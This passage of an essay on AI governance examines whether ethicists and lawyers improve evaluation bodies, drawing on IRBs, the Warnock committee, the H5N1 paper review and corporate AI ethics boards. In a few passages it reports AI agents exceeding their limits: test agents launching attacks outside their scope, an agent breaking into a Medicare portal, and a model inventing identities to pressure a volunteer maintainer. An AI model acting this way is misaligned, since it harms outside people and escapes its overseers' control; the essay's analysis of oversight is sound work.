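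Ethicists don't seem to behave better than other people either. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed almost 600 American professors, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and calling one's mother, and checked some answers against records or direct observation. Ethicists behaved no better overall. About 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. Yet 37% of ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other departments.

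Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published similar results in 2019, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel had checked library records and found that fairly obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable philosophy books.

Ethicists' own conduct matters less than it might seem, because an evaluation body needs them to analyze problems, and a doctor who smokes can still diagnose lung cancer. But Musk once imagined a board whose members had "strong & sensible morals", and a doctorate in ethics is evidently not a way to identify such people.

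### Do lawyers?

Lawyers' predictions are easier to check, because courts eventually decide the cases. For *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Theodore Ruger and colleagues asked 83 legal experts, mostly professors, to predict the outcomes of cases in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from six simple facts about each case, such as the court it came from and the area of law. Over 68 cases, the model was right 75% of the time and the experts 59%.

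The contest was a hard test because the Supreme Court mostly takes cases on which good lawyers disagree. Even so, the experts matched the model in predicting the votes of individual justices, with about 68% correct to the model's 67%. Most legal questions never reach any court because the answer is plain, and lawyers surely do much better on those. But few questions about AGI would have plain answers. No court has decided who is liable when an agent invents a false identity to deceive a volunteer programmer, so a lawyer advising on this has less to go on than the experts in the contest had.

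Lawyers also tend to be too sure of themselves. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American litigators to state the minimum they hoped to achieve in a coming case and how confident they were of achieving it. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that the lawyers were overconfident and that those with more experience judged their chances no better. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fail didn't help. Wishful thinking may explain some of the error, since these lawyers were predicting their own cases. A member of an evaluation body should have less at stake.

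The most encouraging evidence comes from *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave ambiguous legal problems to 253 sitting judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public. They varied politically charged details that should have made no legal difference. The public's answers followed their political sympathies, but the judges mostly agreed with one another whatever their politics, as did the lawyers. When the same judges assessed the risks of climate change and legalizing marijuana, however, they divided much as the public did. Legal training apparently limits the influence of politics on people's legal judgments but does little to limit it when they assess risks.

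An evaluation body should therefore ask a lawyer to interpret a statute, but give no special weight to her opinion on whether a model is too risky to release. When she predicts what a court would do, she should give a probability like everyone else, and someone should check her predictions against what courts decide.

### What they can add

Ethicists and lawyers should take part because they can help with the work that comes before a verdict, such as writing the instructions. AISI's instructions to Astra listed what was in scope and a few things that weren't, but didn't mention the internet. Lawyers have argued for centuries about whether a list of permitted things excludes whatever it doesn't mention, and they routinely add a sentence to make sure. When AISI added one, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the scenarios that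 had caused the most trouble. AISI's researchers thought of the sentence without a lawyer's help, as far as their paper indicates. Still, a lawyer looks for this kind of gap in a first draft, and it mattered in the July test because the agents could reach real people outside it.

An ethicist could have done something similar with the results. She might have asked why a blocked attack counts the same as a successful one, since the two differ in harm but perhaps not in what they reveal about the model. She would probably have noticed that OpenAI's 54,000 tasks and AISI's 100 scenarios protect different people. She might also have objected to treating a volunteer maintainer's time as free. She could make these points without knowing better than anyone else what is right, and nothing Schwitzgebel and Cushman found undermines them. A thoughtful engineer could make them too. Training in ethics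 or law plausibly helps people notice such things sooner, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing evaluation teams that include ethicists or lawyers with teams that don't.

This expertise gives neither profession authority over the final value judgment. A philosopher can't look up how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and the people who would live with the mistake have at least as good a claim to decide. Some of them might sit on the body as lay members, and its voting rules could limit how far specialists prevail over them. The specialists' job is to show the choice clearly to whoever has to make it. For instance, if the testers put a danger at 30%, the specialists can tell a minister that the precaution is worth taking if she thinks a miss would be more than two and a third times as bad as a false alarm. They can then publish her answer with the test results.

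## What does ethics review in medicine and biology show?

Medicine and biology offer the closest thing to the missing comparison, because ethicists and lawyers have served on review bodies there for about fifty years. Four cases are useful to compare because their reviewers had very different powers. They show fairly clearly how review bodies gain and lose influence, but much less about whether the reviews made anyone safer, mostly because nobody measured it.

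| Body | Ethicists and lawyers | Power | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review boards (US) | No reserved seats, but at least one non-scientist | Can stop a study before it begins | Decisions vary between boards; nobody has measured how well they protect subjects |
| Human Genome Project's ethics program (US) | Both, as advisers and as researchers | Could fund research and suggest policies | A large literature and some influence on laws |
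| Warnock Committee, then the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (UK) | A philosopher chaired the committee, which included lawyers | The committee advised; the Authority grants licences | A limit on embryo research that is still law |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (US) | Charter permits both and requires neither | Advises the government | Delayed two papers by some months |

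### Boards that can stop a study

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Congress required such boards in 1974, two years after Americans learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. A university's officials can block a study its board has approved, but they can't allow one the board has rejected.

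An institutional review board (IRB) must have at least five members with varying backgrounds, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020). At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. The non-scientist can be an ethicist or a lawyer, but could also be a priest or an accountant. A board can meet without its chair but not without a non-scientist, according to UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, a guide from an Arkansas medical university. The other members can still outvote the non-scientist. A board may also invite outside specialists to help with a difficult case, but they have no vote under the parallel rule for drug research, in FindLaw's *IRB membership*.

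Nobody knows how well these boards protect people. The main systematic review of the research on them, published by Abbott and Grady in 2011, is subtitled "What we know and what we still need to learn". GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two responsible agencies had never assessed whether the boards' reviews were effective. The agencies had no validated way to measure effectiveness, and the boards' effect is hard to isolate because they are only one of several protections. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to look for measures and adopt them as appropriate. A panel discussed four approaches in October 2024. The health department adopted no new ones, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

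There is better evidence that boards treat the same study differently. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one healthcare improvement study through the boards of 14 sites. Twelve boards used a faster, expedited review, and two discussed the study at a full meeting. Eleven sites had to document participants' consent and three didn't, so whether participants had to sign a form evidently depended in part on where they lived. This was a single low-risk study, and the disagreement doesn't show which boards were right.

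Researchers also complain about delay, though the figures conflict. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites a large study in which the median time from a project's kickoff call to a central board's approval was 216 days, in reply to Tsan's claim that there was no evidence of boards delaying trials. Patel and colleagues found that approval took only 14 days on average, but that researchers had taken 45 days to submit the study, possibly because the regulations were unclear and people interpreted them differently. The whole process can therefore be slow even when the board works quickly, and the 216 days presumably include much paperwork that researchers did before any board saw the study.

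Boards spend much of their attention on consent forms. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a study of a Thai university's committee, reports this as the main finding of most earlier research on how boards deliberate. In one study it cites, members raised informed consent 98% of the time, compared with 21% for minimizing risk. Perhaps the studies under review already carried little risk. It may also matter that any member, whatever their training, can read and correct a form, while reducing a risk may require redesigning the experiment.

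Independent boards, which don't belong to the institution doing the research, handled 48% of the investigational drug research in GAO's figures in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Private equity firms have invested in these boards, which earn fees for their reviews and so have a reason to please the people who submit studies. In 2009, GAO's undercover investigators sent three of them a risky study of a surgical gel that didn't exist. Two rejected it and one approved it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. The companies that signed the White House Accord will also hire their own auditors, and so far nobody has promised to inspect those auditors.

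### Five percent for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, paid for research into its own consequences. James Watson announced the idea in 1988 as head of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The program's share of the NIH project's budget rose from 3% at the start to 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts the program's 2021 budget at $23 million.

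Most of the money went to university researchers as grants. A working group that included experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine advised on the grants and proposed policies. Its task force on insurance wanted to stop insurers from using genetic information against people, and a 1996 federal law barred health insurers from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition in someone who wasn't ill. Dolan and colleagues also credit the program's research with improving consent forms and influencing both the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and the Supreme Court decision against gene patents. They may overstate its influence, because Dolan works at a center that the program funds and laws like these have many causes. Still, the program's researchers had studied the problems years before legislators and judges dealt with them.

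Critics usually say this research had no way to influence decisions about the project itself. In 1992, a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a separate advisory commission because the program was designed mainly to support academic research. Advisers to the genome institute wrote in 2003 that the program had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher thought the program paid too much attention to the social effects of genome research and too little to steering the research. He also thought it couldn't be an independent critic while it was part of the project.

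Watson may have wanted it that way. He said of the program, "It kept us from being attacked", according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group, reported a blunter remark: "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews was not a neutral witness, because she had resigned in February 1996 after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. She cited interference in its budget and position statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed some limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". An outside review that he helped commission then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body, and the group no longer existed by 1997.

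Collins was right about the group's status, but that status was the problem. A fixed share of the budget protected the amount of money for ethics, but the head of the project could still overrule the people who advised on spending it. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes the same 5% rule for research on cooling the planet, and sensibly adds that the ethics funding should be independent. An AGI evaluation body that depends on industry money would need the same protection. It would also need a decision to advise on, and a developer or regulator who has to respond to its advice.

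### Fourteen days

Britain first set up an advisory committee and later created a regulator. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born there in 1978, and in 1982 the government asked Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to lead an inquiry into such treatments and embryo research. A minister told Parliament that its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian (Hansard, 1984).

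Warnock described the committee's reasoning in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*. Treatments that involved only an infertile couple seemed wholly beneficial, but members of the committee and the public hesitated when a third person took part, such as an egg donor or a surrogate mother. She treated this hesitation as something to examine, much as Archard says philosophers test their theories against common-sense morality. So the committee didn't ask a moral expert for the answer, although a philosopher chaired it.

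The Warnock committee recommended allowing research on human embryos only under licence and only up to the 14th day after fertilization. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* explains that the members knew the spinal cord and nervous system hadn't begun to develop by then, so the embryo couldn't suffer. A limit set in days is also easy to check. Three members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos, but everyone else could accept the limit while still disagreeing about what an embryo is owed.

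An American report had proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but the United States never made it law. In Britain, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in 1985 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, and only delaying tactics stopped it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the 14-day limit law in 1990, six years after Warnock's report. Anyone who keeps an embryo in a laboratory beyond the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

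The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. The chair, the deputy chair and at least half of the members must be lay members, meaning neither doctors nor scientists working in the field. The Authority can refuse a licence or attach conditions. In 2016, for example, it let a London laboratory edit the genes of embryos, but the scientists couldn't implant them in a woman.

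Cave, a legal scholar at Durham University, writes that Warnock's report "stood the test of time" and that the legislation, as amended, was still in place in 2022. But the 14-day limit restricted no experiments for most of that time, because more than 30 years passed before scientists could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for even 13 days. Once the limit was likely to restrict real experiments, scientists began asking for an extension. Warnock thought it was too soon. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported the Authority's recommendation in 2024. The Authority had to ask for a change in the law because only Parliament could move the limit.

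### Two bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that could be misused to cause serious harm. In autumn 2011, it reviewed two unpublished papers, by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both scientists had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but 59% of known human cases had been fatal.

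NSABB's 2012 charter lists bioethics and law among more than 20 fields that its members "may" represent. The board in 2011 included a retired judge, Susan Ehrlich, but its work on the H5N1 papers was mostly judging scientific and security risks. In December it unanimously recommended publishing the basic results without the methods and details. Members explained in *Science* that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues, 2012, *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*). The advice wasn't binding, but *Science* and *Nature* both held off publishing, according to CIDRAP News (*NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*).

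The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority didn't think the papers would soon help anyone make a virus both airborne and highly lethal. They expected the data to help countries watch for dangerous mutations, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared as harmful as the natural strain, that his paper would be immediately useful to someone with bad intentions, and that public health agencies weren't equipped to use the data soon.

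The members were therefore divided over facts as well as values, and had to decide before anyone could settle the facts. New evidence probably explains some of the reversal. The revised paper made clear that ferrets hadn't died from catching Fouchier's virus through the air, and the editor of *Science* said the virus had killed ferrets only after researchers put extremely high doses into their windpipes. Ehrlich voted with the minority. If Kahan's findings about judges and risk apply, her legal training gives no particular reason to trust or distrust that vote.

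Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who also voted with the minority, wrote in a leaked letter that NIH had designed the meeting's agenda and chosen the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He said that the experts on how easily others could copy the work did similar research themselves, and that the security briefing was close to useless. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported the letter and disclosed that Osterholm's research center publishes the site. According to the site's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge, replying that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and sent no comments, that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself, and that many members had found the briefing thorough.

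It is hard to judge between them because the meeting was closed. But NIH had funded both studies, and its staff planned the meeting that decided whether they could be published, so someone was likely to suspect bias even if the staff did nothing wrong. Osterholm's remedy was to get technical advice from experts with no stake in the decision. This is a good idea, though such experts may be hard to find in a small field.

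The December recommendation also depended on a secure system, which didn't exist, for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. According to Patterson, participants in later discussions concluded that nobody could build one quickly, if at all. By March there was little realistic middle ground between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

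Publication was a bad stage to begin review in any case. The viruses were already in laboratories, and Fouchier told the March meeting that he had since found another mutation, which wasn't in his paper. The board itself concluded that reviewers should identify dangerous research well before a manuscript is ready. Geography also limited the board's authority. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, and CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was separately considering whether it could use export controls to block his paper.

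### How far the comparison holds for AGI

An IRB reviews a protocol, a document that sets out what researchers will do and to whom. Frontier models have no close equivalent, because developers train, adjust, test and use them in overlapping stages, and the system that a body approves in March may be different by May. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while the company was using it internally, so a review just before public release would have come too late. The bird flu board had the same problem, and the remedy is similar: reviews before a large training run, before internal use, and whenever the model's abilities change substantially.

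IRBs also protect identifiable people who can agree or refuse to take part, while the risks of AGI fall on everyone. Under American rules, a board shouldn't consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This limit presumably keeps boards from blocking research for political reasons. An AGI body that copied this limit would have to ignore most of what worries people about AGI.

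Even a person directly affected by an experiment may not count as a research subject. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system, to see whether they would catch it. The university's ethics board decided that this wasn't research on human subjects. The maintainers, who had never agreed to spend their time on an experiment, later banned the whole university from contributing. A body that reviewed AI tests under the same definition might well have overlooked the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure using invented identities, so its rules should cover anyone a test could affect.

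With that change, the IRB model suits dangerous tests fairly well. A hacking evaluation has a beginning, an end and a written plan, and a committee can refuse it before it starts. The rule that a non-scientist must attend every meeting would also be easy to copy. The model suits the larger decision to build or release AGI much less well, because reviewers could not rely on consent forms.

Competition makes voluntary restraint harder for AI companies than it was for the two journals, which held off together at the government's request. A company that waits for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't. The British system prevents this within one country by requiring every clinic and laboratory to have a licence under the same law, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it. A self-regulatory organization covers only the companies that join. Neither arrangement covers developers abroad,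 and the case for international agreement is stronger for AGI than it was for embryos because an embryo experiment in one country doesn't endanger people in another.

The 14-day rule is the most tempting precedent and perhaps the most misleading. Everybody counts days in the same way, but Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it. The EU's computing threshold is closer to a count of days, but it measures how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous the model is, and better methods could produce the same abilities with less. Britain could take six years to pass its law because science was decades away from the limit, whereas Astra scored about eight times as high as its immediate predecessor with the same software. A law that set a particular test score would probably be out of date before it took effect. Legislators would do better to specify which body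 may grant or refuse licenses, and let that body revise technical thresholds in public under rules that the legislature can change.

Bird flu research is the closest match in the kind of danger involved, because a pandemic, like a dangerous AI system, could harm people who had never heard of the research. Publishing a paper also resembles releasing a model's weights, since neither can be taken back. If an AGI body might recommend giving a model only to vetted users, someone should check beforehand that the vetting works. Otherwise its members may have to vote on a cruder choice than they wanted, as the biosecurity board did.

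An AGI body could also avoid the main failure of IRBs, which is that they operated for decades without anyone finding out how well they worked. GAO's invented surgical gel suggests a cheap way to test this. Several panels, some with an ethicist and a lawyer and some without, could review the same mock case with a serious flaw hidden in it. Someone could then record which panels find the flaw and how long they take.

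## How have the ethics boards of AI companies fared?

Nobody has run that experiment on company ethics boards either, but some have faced unplanned tests. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board broadly as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers outside advisers, staff committees and even a trust that elects a company's directors. Some of these bodies collapsed at their first serious test. Others have lasted, but a board can last because it gives good advice or because it never obstructs the company.

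### Nine days at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on problems such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a report on its discussions, but it had no power to stop anything. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, several computer scientists, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company, but nobody who worked as a lawyer. Another member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

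More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, mainly because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat. Floridi stayed but publicly called James's appointment a grave error. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Google had a fair reason to want a conservative on the council, since people of every political view use its products. But it chose all eight members itself and announced them together, so nobody outside the company had much reason to defend the choice. Because the council never gave any advice, its collapse is evidence only about appointments.

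### Armed drones for schools

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. Its members included the law professors Barry Friedman, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones, and a majority voted against it. Weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. As Schuett and colleagues note, Axon hadn't consulted the board about this plan, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

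Axon paused the project as the resignations became known. The members therefore seem to have had more influence by resigning than by voting, although other critics were also attacking the plan and may have caused the pause. Resigning also works only once, and Axon's next ethics council has a narrower job than the old board, giving feedback on a limited number of products. The board had already given its advice on armed drones and nothing obliged Axon to ask again, so better lawyers wouldn't have prevented this.

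### A court for posts

Meta's Oversight Board has much more formal protection. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, suggested to the company in 2018 that it create something like a supreme court for disputes about Facebook posts. The board began taking cases in 2020. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, whose trustees oversee a separate company that employs the board's staff. Meta picked the first four co-chairs, three of them legal scholars, and then chose the other members with them.

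The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, so Meta has to restore or remove the post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta can refuse these, but it has to reply publicly, usually within 60 days, and explain why. By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had acted on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That count includes recommendations on which Meta had only reported progress, so the share it had fully carried out is smaller.

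The board's best-known test was Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that it was indefinite, a penalty Facebook's rules didn't contain. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook settled on a two-year suspension. Although the board had binding powers, Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions about the case, so the board had to judge the company partly on what it was willing to disclose.

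In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting its Oversight Board. Three months later, when the board ruled on some related posts, it criticized the announcement as hasty. The board was still taking cases in 2026, but it has never been able to veto Meta's policies or products.

An AGI evaluation body could fairly easily copy the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and the board's practice of publishing its reasons, but the board's binding power is harder to copy. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while withholding a frontier model could cost its developer billions, so a company that accepts binding rulings on posts might well refuse them on model releases.

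### Committees inside the company

Microsoft's Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) is made up of company staff and advises the company's leaders. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who helped found it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of its advice. He didn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check this. Schuett and colleagues give a similar example from DeepMind, whose internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

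Members of staff committees can hear about a product early, understand how it works, and see things the company wouldn't show outsiders. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and they rarely tell the public when it has ignored them. Aether has lasted longer than Google's council and Axon's board, but that may only mean that its disagreements with Microsoft stayed private.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a better claim to power because its members come from the boards that govern the company. OpenAI set it up in 2024 with Sam Altman as a member, and he left it later that year. The committee then had four members, none of them an ethicist. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the others were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

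The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe, though Kolter himself describes a weaker power to request delays. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's, although he may attend the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Having a chair who owes no duty to the for-profit's shareholders is a sensible protection, but the other three members had no such separation.

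Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If they were still confidential in 2026, outsiders can't tell whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's pauses in training that year or in the restrictions on Astra. A power over releases also wouldn't have covered the Medicare agent. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee in 2025, particularly if it could hire its own staff, but he warned that the commitments might not be put into practice.

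OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only advises the company on what healthy use of AI looks like, and OpenAI said that it remained responsible for its own decisions. The company announced the council in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its eight members study psychology, psychiatry or how technology affects young people. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and he didn't mention the council. He may still have consulted its members, but the omission shows how little a company has to say about its advisers when it announces a product they might have views on.

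### The trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors and doesn't review its models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes the trust as a way to make some directors answer to somebody other than shareholders. The trust elects them through a special class of stock, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Several lawyers helped design the trust, including Feldman, who had proposed Meta's board.

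Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board majority presumably could.

The trust's majority is weaker than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarizes an Associated Press report, says that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the seventh director. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee. If these reports are right, the trust can fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

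Vacancies can also leave the trust without its board majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the company's charter, one of the trust's four board seats became empty in May and was still empty in early October 2026. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break ties. Directors don't necessarily vote with whoever elected them.

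Some of the trust's rules are secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said that it could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. loops adds that the trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but that the trust agreement wasn't public. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise over time, but it didn't say how large the share was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, argues that such an agreement could easily leave trustees with no practical power even if its drafters meant well. The share sale has since clarified the election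 rights, but those rights don't help much if shareholders can easily take them away.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their successors. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* says they consult the company. Nine people have served so far.

| Trustee | Work when appointed | Time on the trust | Reason for leaving |
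|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of a global health nonprofit | Since 2023, as chair | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023–2024 | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of a development charity | 2023 – January 2026 | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of a charity | 2023 – January 2026 | Term ended |
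| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | Since 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of a foreign policy think tank, formerly a judge | January – August 2026 | Joined Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, formerly chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist | Since October 2026 | |

The trust's first members were mostly charity and policy executives, and its membership now leans towards government and science. None of the nine is an ethicist by profession. The only legal expert was Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who stayed for less than seven months. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar's seat was still vacant after Stubbs joined. Anthropic's 2023 description listed the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy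 and social enterprise, so the lack of ethicists looks deliberate. It is defensible, because choosing good directors mostly requires judging people, which philosophers have no special training to do.

Cuéllar, a former trustee, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer and reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Trustees who know that the company might hire them next have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even though they own no shares. There is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee, and his experience suits the job. Anthropic announced the move without mentioning any waiting period between the two roles. Barring former trustees from working for the company for, say, two years would rule out a few good candidates but make the trust's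 independence much easier to believe in.

The trustees and Anthropic's managers haven't had a public dispute, so outsiders still have to judge the trust's strength mostly from documents. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment it wasn't yet ready to recommend to others.

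### Is it ethics washing?

Critics of company ethics boards often accuse the companies of ethics washing, which means setting up an ethics body for appearance without giving it influence over decisions. They worry that customers may trust a product more if they think respected outsiders have approved it, and that legislators may see less need for a regulator if they believe a company already has a good ethics board.

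Companies usually reply that outside advice can be sincere without being binding, and that managers must remain responsible for what the company does. Smith said it was unfortunate that Axon's advisers had left before the company could address their technical questions. Microsoft could cite the sales that Horvitz mentioned, and Axon its decision on face recognition. These answers are reasonable up to a point, because a board that changed even one important decision wasn't purely for show.

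A company may follow advice when doing so is easy and ignore it when it isn't, without having planned to deceive anyone. Axon may have been sincere in 2018 and still have found its board inconvenient in 2022. Looking at what a company did when its board disagreed with it is therefore more useful than guessing at its motives. Outsiders can do this only if someone makes the disagreement public. Axon's and Meta's boards did so, but the internal committees mostly haven't.

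An honest board can also do harm if people rely on it too much. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to catch mistakes, which is especially dangerous when a part-time board can review the work only briefly.

### Appointments, information, delay and publication

The table compares six of these bodies on four points. OpenAI's well-being council isn't in it, but like Google's council it can only advise, and the company chose its members.

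| Body | Who appoints members | Access to information | Power to delay a product | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Never tested | None | Closed before its planned report |
| Axon's board | Axon chose the original members | Briefings on products, but no consultation on the school drones | None | Reports and a public resignation statement |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the co-chairs at first | Can question Meta, which may refuse to answer | None, though rulings on posts are binding | Decisions with reasons |
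| Microsoft's Aether | Microsoft | Members work inside the company | Advice only | Little |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board | The chair can attend company board meetings | Can halt or request delays, depending on the account | Confidential proceedings |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, who consult the company | Advance notice of some major actions | Only through the directors it elects | Its agreement was unpublished in October 2026 |

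Boards whose members were chosen by the company have both collapsed and survived. Google and Axon chose the members of their boards, which collapsed, but Microsoft also chose the members of Aether, which survived. Power over a product doesn't explain which boards lasted either, since Meta's board has lasted without any. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust have the strongest formal powers over an AI developer, but they are also among the hardest bodies to judge because so much of what they do is private.

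Six or seven famous cases can't show what makes an ethics board succeed. Boards become famous through scandals or because their companies are famous, so the list leaves out any that worked quietly for years or disappeared without news coverage. The four features also aren't independent. A company that already takes advice seriously may be more willing to give its board real powers, so the board could look effective even if those powers did little.

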